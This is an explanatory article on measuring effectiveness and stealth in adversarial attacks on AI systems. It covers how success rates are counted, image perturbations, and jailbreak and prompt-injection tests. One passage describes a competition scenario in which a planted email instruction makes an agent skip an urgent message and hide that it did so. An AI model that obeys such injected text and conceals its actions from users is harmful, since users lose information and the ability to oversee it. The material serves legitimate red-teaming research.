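# Effectiveness and stealth in adversarial testing: does a more realistic attack succeed less often?

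## What do effectiveness and stealth mean in an adversarial test?

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system with inputs designed to make it fail. Security researchers do it to find weaknesses before real attackers use them. They judge an attack by its effectiveness (how often it works) and often also by its stealth (whether anyone would notice it) or realism (whether a real attacker could and would produce it).

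A harmless example comes from film reviews. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, attacked BERT, a language model from Google, in a version that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The model labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, which is right. With "films" in place of "film", the label became positive. (The caption to their example has the flip going the other way, but nobody could read the sentence as praise for the film.)

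BERT is the target model, the system the tester tries to make fail. The original sentence is the seed, the ordinary input from which a tester builds one attack. Morris and colleagues define success through yes-or-no conditions. A goal function $G$ is true when the attacker gets the result they wanted, in this case a wrong label. The constraints $C_1$ to $C_n$ are the other conditions the altered text must satisfy. For the film review, the new word had to lie close to the old one in a numerical map of word meanings, the whole sentence had to stay close to the original by a similar measure, and a grammar checker had to find no new mistakes. The attack succeeds only if $G$ and every constraint are true. Under strict constraints, the attack could flip the labels of far fewer reviews.

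An attack's goal and constraints should follow from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The imagined attacker on the film reviews wants any wrong label, can submit texts to the classifier and see its outputs, cannot see its inner workings, and may swap words for near-synonyms. Many researchers call this level of access black-box, and use "white-box" when the attacker has the model's parameters. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, class an attacker who can query the model as grey-box and keep "black-box" for one who cannot.

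Chatbots and agents (AI systems that use tools and take actions) face two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text an attacker plants in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to steer what the agent does. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes this weakness to applications joining untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. It calls the planted kind "indirect" because a user can also type an injection directly.

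### What a success rate counts

The usual measure of effectiveness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. But "cases" can mean several things. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten seeds. The attack succeeds eight times on one seed, including the first attempt, and once on each of four others, always on a later attempt. It never succeeds on the remaining five. These results support at least three success rates: 12% of all attempts succeeded, 50% of seeds had at least one success, and 10% of seeds had a success on the first attempt.

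| What the tester counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| The first attempt on each seed | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Seeds with at least one success in ten attempts | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Morris and colleagues count by seed, so each review is one success or one failure, even though the search behind it queried the model about 27 times on average. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts by attempt. It reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with an ASR of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, yet participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% figure better fits a threat model in which the attacker gets one try at an unfamiliar agent, and the 35% figure better fits one in which the attacker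 can keep trying until something works.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 2.5%, because the denominator no longer included attacks that had worked on none.

Repetition alone can lift a rate a long way. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

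$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of $p$ = 1%, which becomes about 60% after 90 attempts with no improvement in the attack. In practice, success can rise more slowly than the formula predicts. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections beat Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The most likely reason for the gap is that targets differ in difficulty, so the easy ones soon fall and further attempts add few successes against the rest.

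Researchers have compared success rates of different kinds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 sampled responses per request and needed only one success, while the second had a single response. With 392 samples, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They also sent unaltered requests to Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each at a highly random setting. This counted as a success on 83% of the requests, whereas the study that compiled them had reported 31% for a single response, under a different judge. They considered many of those requests fairly innocent, so neither rate is a good guide to danger, but the increase is large enough to hide most differences between attack methods.

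Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how the test is set up. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that wraps the request in a science-fiction story and another that keeps rewording it. Against the open model Vicuna, rewording had a success rate of 64% and the story 32%. They then allowed the story attack five responses instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one. The story's success rate rose to 66%, and rewording's fell to 16%. Because this changed the search as well as the number of tries, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

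The number of successes also depends on how success is judged. In the same experiments, requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, scored 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. They scored 2.7% when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

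To compare stealthy and blunt attacks fairly, a test needs to use the same seeds, the same number of tries and the same judge for both. A stealthy attack with ten tries can easily outscore a blunt one with a single try just because it had more tries.

### Five meanings of stealth

Zhang and colleagues describe how, over the past decade, computer vision researchers have moved from pursuing only an attack's success to balancing it against stealth and other aims. Researchers have used "stealthy", "natural" and "realistic" for at least five different properties, and an attack can easily have one without another.

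**A change too small to see.** This is the classic requirement for images. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define adversarial noise as a change that people cannot perceive but that misleads the model. Three distances between the original and the altered image commonly stand in for human eyesight: $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance over all pixel values, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. These are rough substitutes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change by any such measure. Changes to text can hardly ever be imperceptible, since a reader who has both versions can always see the added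 "s" in "films".

An altered input can also be stealthy if it **looks ordinary**, since people usually don't have the original to compare it with. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see, so it fails the previous test, but drivers pass signs with stickers every day without suspicion. What counts as ordinary depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues remark that a sentence can be unsuspicious in a kindergartner's homework but suspicious in an academic paper. They measure this kind of stealth by mixing real and altered texts and asking people which are which. If the judges do no better than the 50% expected from guessing, they can't detect the alterations.

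An altered input is **valid** if it is still what it is presented as. A review must keep its meaning, a photograph must keep its true label, and a malicious program must still run. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" looks ordinary but is invalid as a paraphrase of Shakespeare because it changes the meaning. A change can also preserve the meaning but not the true label. In another example from Morris and colleagues, where the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer.

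**Stealth can also mean that an input gets past a detector**, which is a program rather than a person. For text, a common signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so a perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has high perplexity, but a fluent, plainly harmful request can have low perplexity and pass, even though any human moderator would notice it. Conversely, an image change that no person can see may still leave a statistical pattern that a program detects.

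How long a detector keeps working depends on whether the attacker adapts to it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a fixed attack method produces a stable pattern, which the defender can learn to recognise. An adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns with the defence or constraint in mind, removes that pattern. Many published detectors for altered images failed against adaptive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that recent defences for language models failed in the same way, including some that had reported an attack success rate of 0% before anyone attacked them adaptively.

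Stealth can mean that the victim does not notice the outcome of an attack. Users of an agent mostly read only its final answer, so they can miss an injection that would be obvious to anyone who read it. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees no sign of trouble. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues required an attack to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the final answer met a set of conditions, which always included concealment.

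A joint success rate is the share of attacks that reach the goal and also go unnoticed. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those cases, its answer also hid the action, which gives the 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues report as its attack success rate (ASR). Without the concealment condition, the measured rate for the same attacks would have been about twice as high.

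### Which attackers need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that matched the rules under which researchers test image classifiers. They sorted attackers by what the input must preserve and who is watching, and several of these attackers have no human observer to fool.

Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that detects copyrighted video. The viewers want the stream to work, so they tolerate odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers and malware authors do not start from an existing input and can send anything that carries the advertisement or runs the malicious code. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has even more freedom, and can hold anything in front of the camera.

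Looking ordinary starts to matter when a person is present. In another of their cases, people on a banned list try to get past face-recognition cameras while guards patrol the area. They can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the disguise would not have to look like one.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attacker whose changes must be indistinguishable from the original, the condition that dominated research at the time. In the most popular example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that it looks normal but makes self-driving cars crash. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and failing to find an example in 2018 does not prove that none exists. They also grant that a less visible attack is easier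 to deny and may run longer before someone catches it. Their survey does establish that invisibility is one benefit to be weighed against others, and that a researcher who makes it a condition of success should identify an attacker who would need it.

The same scheme applies to jailbreaks and injections, although it is older than both. The user types the jailbreak, so there is no bystander who might notice it. The prompt has to get past only the target model and any automatic filter, but it must keep enough of the original request for the answer to be useful. With an injection, whether a person reads the planted text depends on where it is placed, but someone nearly always reads the agent's final answer.

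Realism also depends on what the attacker can access and know, which is separate from whether the attack is noticed. Guesmi and colleagues distinguish a digital attacker, who edits the pixels that enter the model, from a physical one, who can only change objects in front of the camera and whose attack is somewhat weakened by lighting, distance and the lens. The injection competition tested concealment realistically, but participants saw the whole conversation before the point of injection and the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

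## Why should realism lower the success rate, and when does that reasoning fail?

We might expect realism to lower the success rate because it limits which attacks a tester can use. Suppose a tester may alter a photograph as long as no pixel changes by more than 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and then tightens the limit to 8 steps. Every image that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so the change only removes options.

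Write $A(x)$ for the set of inputs the attacker may use for seed $x$. An exhaustive search tries every member of $A(x)$ and counts the seed as a success if at least one of them makes the target model fail. Then

$$A_{\text{tight}}(x)\subseteq A_{\text{loose}}(x)\ \text{for every seed } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{tight}}\le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{loose}},$$

where the ASR is the share of seeds with at least one successful attack. It can stay the same when the constraint tightens, but it cannot rise.

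The argument holds only if the model, the seeds and the rule for judging success are the same for both attacks, and one attack's allowed set lies inside the other's. Realism often breaks this last condition. A sticker on a stop sign is more realistic than faint noise over the whole picture, but it changes some pixels a great deal, so neither set of images contains the other and the argument can't be used to predict which attack will succeed more often. The argument is also about what the attacker is allowed to do, and a looser limit allows conspicuous changes without requiring them. Much of the misuse of the argument in practice comes from comparing attacks that are conspicuous with attacks that are not.

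Where the conditions hold, the argument is certain enough that a result contradicting it suggests a faulty test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for image classifiers, recommends plotting the attack's success rate against how much the attacker may change the image. If the success rate falls as this limit rises, the attack is probably flawed. With no limit, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else.

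*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies these checks to a published defence called AI-Guardian. In the defence's original evaluation, several curves showed attack success falling as the limit on pixel changes rose, which was a sign that the attacks were weak. Attack success was also no more than 30% at a limit of 2.0, even though pixel values ran only from 0 to 1 and the attacker was therefore free to replace the whole image. A new attack designed for the defence forced a label of the attacker's choice in 92% of cases, with a limit of 0.25.

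### How to trace a frontier

The subset argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. To find the size, a tester needs the frontier, which is the highest success rate attainable at each level of stealth. The idea comes from the study of decisions with several goals. One attack *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on both success rate and stealth and strictly better on at least one. The frontier consists of the Pareto-optimal attacks, which are those that no other attack dominates.

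*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition to a single image, with the goals of making a small change and getting low confidence in the correct label. It plots the lowest confidence an attacker can reach at each size of change $z$, and states that this curve can never rise as $z$ grows. That would be true if $z$ were the maximum size allowed, but the paper's formula considers only changes of size exactly $z$, and a larger change can lower confidence less than a smaller one.

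On the frontier for a set of seeds, the success rate at a limit $z$ is the share of seeds for which the smallest change that works is no larger than $z$.

The most common way to trace the curve is to **sweep a budget**, which means running the strongest available attack under a fixed limit, recording the result and repeating with other limits. Guo, Gong and colleagues divide the range into ten equal steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that attacks that look for the smallest working change need only one run per image, because sorting those changes by size gives the whole curve.

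Another way is to **weight the two objectives** and add them up. The search minimises

$$\ell(x') + \lambda\,\delta(x,x'),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the altered input $x'$ fools the model, $\delta$ measures how far it is from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of being noticed. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one compromise. But a weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose three attacks have success scores of 90, 40 and 0 and stealth scores of 0, 50 and 100. None dominates another, yet no weighting ever selects the middle one. It beats the blunt attack only if stealth has more than half the weight, and beats the stealthiest only if stealth has less than four-ninths.

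A **multi-objective search** avoids fixing the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth in advance. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) describes its method as the first attempt to generate attacks this way. The program keeps a population of altered images, combines and mutates them, and retains a range of good compromises, from the untouched original to heavily altered versions. One run returns a set of these compromises. In the variant the paper sets out in detail, the program judges a candidate by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal instead of by a sum. This rule would find the middle attack in the example above. Suzuki and colleagues say the search is not guaranteed to find better attacks than earlier methods did.

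*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, by Williams and Li, redefines dominance to suit an attacker, who has no use for a subtle change that fails to fool the model. In its search, an image that fools the model always ranks above one that doesn't. If both fool it, the one with the smaller change ranks higher, and if neither does, the one closer to fooling it ranks higher. This rule puts almost any two candidates in order, so the search heads for the least visible successful attack on each image instead of mapping every compromise between success and visibility.

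### A constraint can guide an incomplete search

A tester can try only a tiny part of the allowed set of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. The success rate therefore depends on how common successful inputs are in the part the tester samples.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 allowed inputs fool the model, and a constraint leaves 100 inputs, of which 5 fool it. A tester who tries every allowed input will succeed either way. A tester who draws 20 inputs at random, with repeats allowed, has an 18% chance of at least one success without the constraint and a 64% chance with it. The chance rises because the constraint removes half of the inputs that fool the model but about 90% of those that don't.

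Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, found both effects in the same kind of attack, which allowed only smooth changes across an image. They first used an attack guided by the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. It succeeded on 100% of images with all 150,528 values free to vary and with only 2,352, but the rate fell to 95.5% with 588 and 56% with 147. With a search this strong, the constraint could only lower the success rate.

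Random noise of a fixed size fooled the model least often when it was drawn from the full space, and most often when it was drawn from a space with one sixty-fourth as many dimensions. Attacks that could only query the model also improved, and one needed about a quarter as many queries to find an image with an imperceptible change.

Whether a smaller search space helps an attack depends partly on which changes remain in it. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of smooth, medium, fine or randomly chosen components, and the smooth ones always did best. But once the unconstrained attack had enough steps to succeed consistently, "constraining the space only limits the attack". These results show that a constraint can help, but this one did not make the attack stealthier. At the size of change tested,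 people could see the smooth changes more easily than the unconstrained ones.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests stealth itself by modifying seven existing image attacks to penalize the largest pixel change. These were transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the image against a substitute model and then uses it on other models. The penalty reduced a standard measure of visible difference by 17% on average. Success, averaged over the substitute and seven other models, rose for six of the seven attacks, but by only 0.15 to 1.84 percentage points, and Dai and colleagues had chosen the strength of the penalty separately for each attack. These results are weak evidence that stealth helps an attack succeed, but fairly good evidence that an attack can gain some stealth with almost no loss of success.

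In a transfer attack, the search optimises against a substitute model, so even a perfect search could settle on an image that exploits a quirk of that one model. Sharma and colleagues describe transfer as a problem of generalisation for this reason. A penalty that steers the search away from extreme solutions may therefore lower the success rate on the substitute but raise it on other models.

Optimisation researchers have seen similar effects outside security. *Multi-Objectivizing Software Configuration Tuning* (2021) explains how a second objective can free a search from a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A search with one objective discards any candidate that scores worse, while a search with two keeps a candidate that is worse on one but better on the other, and that candidate may lead to a better solution. But *Empirical Study on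 the Benefits of Multiobjectivization for Solving Single-Objective Problems* (2020) cites work in which an added objective made the search worse, so adding a stealth objective won't reliably make attacks stronger.

### Developers train models against the familiar attacks

The blunt attack in a comparison is usually well known, and developers may have trained the target to resist it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing a defence only with the attack its developers used in training. Even if that attack was once the strongest available, it probably no longer is against a model trained to resist it.

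An extreme case involves a quick attack that shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount in one step. Developers can add images altered this way, with their correct labels, to the training data, but sometimes the model then learns to handle that exact step and little else, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that large changes fooled a model more often than small ones before catastrophic overfitting, and less often afterwards. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes such models as seeming robust at the maximum change while failing at smaller ones.

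A tester who used only the one-step attack would see success rise as the limit tightened, and might conclude that subtler attacks are stronger. The subset argument is still correct, because the large limit also allowed the small changes, even though the one-step attack didn't use them.

Less extreme versions of this are probably more common. Sharma and colleagues found that smooth changes worked about as well on a classifier trained against attacks as on an ordinary one, while the unconstrained attack did much worse on the trained classifier. They concluded that the defence relied on attacks being fine-grained. For language models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found near-zero success for a family of fixed prompt transformations and higher rates for attacks that adapt as they go. That comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to training. When a new,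 stealthy attack beats an old, blunt one, the reason may be its novelty more than its stealth.

### When a detector stands in front of the target

So far, success has meant that the target model fails. If a detector screens inputs before they reach the target, the attacker gains only from attacks that work *and* get past it. With $N$ attacks, a success rate $s$ against the unprotected target and a detection rate $d$, the expected number of joint successes is

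$$N\,s\,(1-d),$$

provided that detection and success are independent, so that the detector catches working attacks exactly as often as failed ones. Here is a constructed example with 100 attacks at each of three levels of stealth.

| Stealth | Would succeed without a detector | Share the detector catches | Joint successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 95% | 4.5 |
| Medium | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| High | 20 | 5% | 19 |

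The medium level is best. Without the detector, the low level would rank first, and a tester who looked only at evasion would choose the high level. This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because an attacker who is free to be conspicuous can also choose the medium level.

Independence is a strong assumption, because whatever makes an attack effective, such as an explicit command in a planted email, may also be what the detector recognises. At the medium level, 60 attacks would succeed if undetected and 50 evade detection. The number that do both could be as low as 10 if the detector mostly catches attacks that would have worked, or as high as 50 if it mostly catches ones that would have failed. The range is only 15 to 20 at the high level and 0 to 5 at the low level. The low level therefore comes last however detection and success are related, but the order of the other two can reverse.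 Testers should directly count the attacks that both succeed and evade detection, as the prompt-injection competition did with its concealment check, instead of multiplying two separately measured rates.

Detection may also limit the attacker's later attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair ASR* that repeated hostile queries to a commercial model can lead to warnings, restrictions or a suspended account. The table doesn't include this effect, which would count most against the low level.

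### Why a chart of attack methods is not a frontier

Even if stealthier attacks succeed less often across many published studies, that doesn't show what would happen if one attacker became stealthier, because the attacks differ in more than stealth.

Dai and colleagues ran seven attacks with the same limit of 16 brightness steps. They measured visible difference with LPIPS, a neural network score that is lower when two images look more alike. A basic attack called PGD scored 0.155 and succeeded 32% of the time, while the strongest, OPS, scored 0.293 and succeeded 96% of the time. These two results suggest that an attack must visibly damage the image to succeed.

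They then varied the limit for each attack. The stronger attacks could reach PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller limits, and their images then looked better than PGD's, so PGD had appeared stealthy only because it was weak. In another comparison, at a success rate of about 63%, three attacks designed for stealth scored between 0.156 and 0.320 on LPIPS, while OPS with the added penalty scored 0.042.

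The ranking of the methods was an artefact of testing at one fixed limit, but OPS still had to give up most of its 96% success rate to become so stealthy. Dai and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call the conflict between success and stealth itself an artefact. Their stealth scores also come from image-quality formulas, and they did not ask people what they could see.

Differences in search effort can mislead in the same way. He and colleagues compared eleven jailbreak methods at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Against one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a search directed by a second language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while a method that keeps trying random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within a hundred calls, the random method was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5% for the directed search. If one of these methods produces more natural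 prompts than the other, naturalness would appear to help at one of these call limits and hurt at the other.

Even a single attack method's success rate can vary with its configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one jailbreak method with three templates on the open model Mistral-7B. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests, but 88% of requests succeeded with at least one of the three. An attacker who can read a model's parameters can also do everything an ordinary user can, and more, so comparing gibberish built with full access to readable text built without it mixes the effect of readability with the effect of access.

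A better estimate of the frontier takes the best result from many attacks at each budget. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split well-known image attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. None was best at every budget. They therefore defined a Pareto Ensemble Attack, an imaginary attacker who always uses whichever attack works best at the budget in question, and ranked real attacks by how far their curves fell short of it. They also counted computing time as part of the budget:

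$$B = \text{size of the change} + \theta \times \text{computing time},$$

where $\theta$ is larger for an attacker who is short of time. With this definition, an attack that makes a slightly smaller change after hours of computation may no longer be on the frontier.

The ensemble is limited by the attacks in it, as Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge. Any measured frontier is a lower bound on the true one, since a better search might find successes that every existing attack missed. If success falls when a tester adds a realism constraint, fewer seeds may have a successful input, or the successful inputs may just be harder to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of search steps to see whether an attack has finished improving. Running this check on both the constrained and unconstrained attacks helps to tell these explanations apart. If only the constrained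 attack keeps improving, at least part of the measured drop in success was due to too little search.

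## Do less visible image attacks fool classifiers less often?

The effect of stealth on attack success is easiest to measure for images, because a tester can set the permitted change with one number. Researchers usually limit the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and call this limit a pixel budget. With a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, an attacker may turn a value of 120 into anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8 but may not change even one by 9. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, where the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

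The frontier is the highest success rate that any attack can reach at each budget. At a budget of zero, it equals the model's ordinary error rate, unless the tester leaves out images that the model already gets wrong.

Success rates at very large budgets mean little, because a budget is supposed to be small enough that an image's true label can't change. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, points out that a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey. A classifier has to give all these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes, at least 90% of them count as successful attacks, even though nobody could say what the correct label is.

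*DEEPSEC*, a 2019 platform by Ling, Ji and colleagues for comparing attacks and defences, reported that experiments confirmed a trade-off between misclassification and imperceptibility. The direction matches the subset argument's prediction, but the data are poor. For a one-step attack on handwritten digits, the platform's success rate was 30.4%, while Carlini reached 66% on the same model with a new implementation. In another test, the attacker did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which also suggests that the attacks were faulty. With errors this large, we can't use the platform's results to judge how steep the trade-off is.

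### What people notice

Plotting attack success against the pixel budget shows how much stealth reduces success only if the budget reflects how visible the changes are to people. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with 20 attacks on six image collections. Half were evasion attacks, which alter the input to a model that hasn't been tampered with. The rest were backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with the model so that a trigger pattern in an image changes its answer. Computer science students gave 30,369 judgements in three settings.

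| What participants could compare with | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three ordinary images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Most of the attacks were plainly visible. Noise-based evasion attacks, most of them with a budget of 8, were harder to spot than average, but participants still flagged 62.0% of them side by side and 49.4% with ordinary images for comparison. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8 is usually too large to escape notice. That may be a little harsh for large photographs, where busy detail hides noise. Many of their test images were tiny images enlarged fourfold, and some of these have plain backgrounds, where noise stands out.

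They also take the last row of the table as evidence that people who don't know the data are no easier to fool. But between the second and third settings, false alarms rose by 11 percentage points and correct detections by only 6. Participants without any reference were more suspicious, and slightly worse at telling altered images from ordinary ones.

For some attacks, the budget is a poor guide to what people notice. One backdoor slightly warps the image. Its largest pixel change averaged more than four times that of the one-step noise attack, because even a small shift in an edge greatly changes the pixel values along it. Yet participants noticed the warping in only 28.5% of side-by-side comparisons, the second-lowest rate of all. Another backdoor applies an Instagram filter. Participants spotted it 98.6% of the time when the image was shown next to the original, but only 33% to 39% of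 the time without the original, since filtered photographs are common.

More elaborate formulas helped only partly. Liu and colleagues computed 24 measures of image similarity or quality, and 11 of them correlated strongly with what people noticed when they saw images side by side. None correlated strongly in the other two settings, which are closer to how people would encounter an attack in practice. The study measured visibility but not success, so it can't establish a trade-off between the two. It does show that people could notice many attacks that their designers called stealthy.

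### Compression and detectors

An image that fools a model on the attacker's computer may no longer fool it after a website compresses the image. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and a subtle attack may consist of that kind of detail.

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured whether less visible attacks fool classifiers less often. They compared four attacks that change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" by sending it queries and reading its confidence scores. They also trained a detector on the images' frequency patterns and asked 127 people to rate how altered each image looked. Their own attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its estimates of how each pixel affects the model, so its changes come out smooth.

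| Attack | Rated unaltered or slightly altered | Lost less than 0.3 confidence after compression | Lost less than 0.05 | Detector score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 5% | 1% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 89% | 19% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 27% | 4% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | 9% | 27% | 15% | 0.96 |

The images that people rated all had a pixel budget of 0.05, yet the share that passed as nearly unaltered ranged from 9% to 82%. (The other columns come from images with a budget of 0.1.) SimBA-DCT was the hardest attack for people to see, but the detector caught it more easily than the much more visible SimBA. SimBA-DCT concentrates its changes in one part of the frequency spectrum.

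Panebianco and colleagues describe the 89% for ECLIPSE as adversarial success after compression. That is too generous, because their algorithm stops as soon as the model's confidence in the wrong label passes 0.5, and an image may no longer fool the model if that confidence then drops by 0.25. By their stricter measure, 19% of the ECLIPSE images survived compression, slightly more than the 15% for the Square Attack.

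ECLIPSE was also tested without its blurring step. Without it, the share of images that survived compression by the strict measure fell from 18.67% to 0.67%. More than half of the participants found the blurred version more visible. Comparing four different attacks can't isolate the effect of stealth on success, but here the rest of the attack stayed the same, so this is better evidence of a trade-off in which the coarser changes that survive compression are also easier to see.

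### Disguise on a car

Repainting a car greatly changes most of its pixels, so a pixel budget is no use for judging an attack made with paint. The attacker has to make the change look like something people expect, rather than keep it small. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a driving simulator to design camouflage that stops a detector from recognising a car. A diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, produces the pattern from a text description such as "yellow black graffiti". The attack attaches extra numbers to the encoded description and adjusts them to lower the detector's confidence.

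A threshold $\tau$ keeps each of these numbers between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. When $\tau$ is small, the generator stays close to what the words describe. Lyu and colleagues measured the attack's effect by the detector's average precision, which combines the share of cars it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection is correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lower average precision means a stronger attack, and the detector scored 0.712 on a car in ordinary paint.

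| Threshold $\tau$ | Detector's average precision | Naturalness score from people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Loosening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 made the pattern less natural and the attack stronger, which fits the steady trade-off the paper describes. Loosening it beyond 0.5 made the pattern less natural and the attack weaker. The unlimited search must have missed better patterns than the one it found, so the threshold seems to have guided the search as well as restricted it. The table covers only one description and one detector, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

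Lyu and colleagues also compared their camouflage with four earlier designs. Forty-five people rated its naturalness 2.84 out of 5, against 1.84 to 2.11 for the others. Average precision over six detectors was 0.495, about the same as the 0.504 for the strongest earlier design. These results suggest that the extra naturalness didn't make the attack less effective, but the comparison used the earlier researchers' published textures, so it didn't control for the amount of search. Those researchers had also mostly optimised for effect. The new camouflage still scored far below ordinary paint, which people rated 4.68 for naturalness.

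Among the new method's patterns, those based on natural objects, such as snakeskin or zebra stripes, were slightly weaker on average than abstract ones, by about 0.03 in average precision. The camouflage also worked outside the simulator. On a printed 1:12 scale model, it cut the detector's average precision from 0.705 to 0.363, though that test included no conspicuous camouflage for comparison.

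### Can image generators avoid the trade-off?

If a generator already produces realistic pictures, an attacker might be able to search them for one that fools the classifier and lose little realism. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, tried this with an older kind of generator, which learns by competing against a network trained to spot fakes. They rewarded the generator for both realism and fooling a classifier, and measured the direction in which each reward pushed its parameters. When they trained it from scratch, the two directions became nearly opposite. Training for realism first and adding the reward for fooling the classifier later reduced this conflict.

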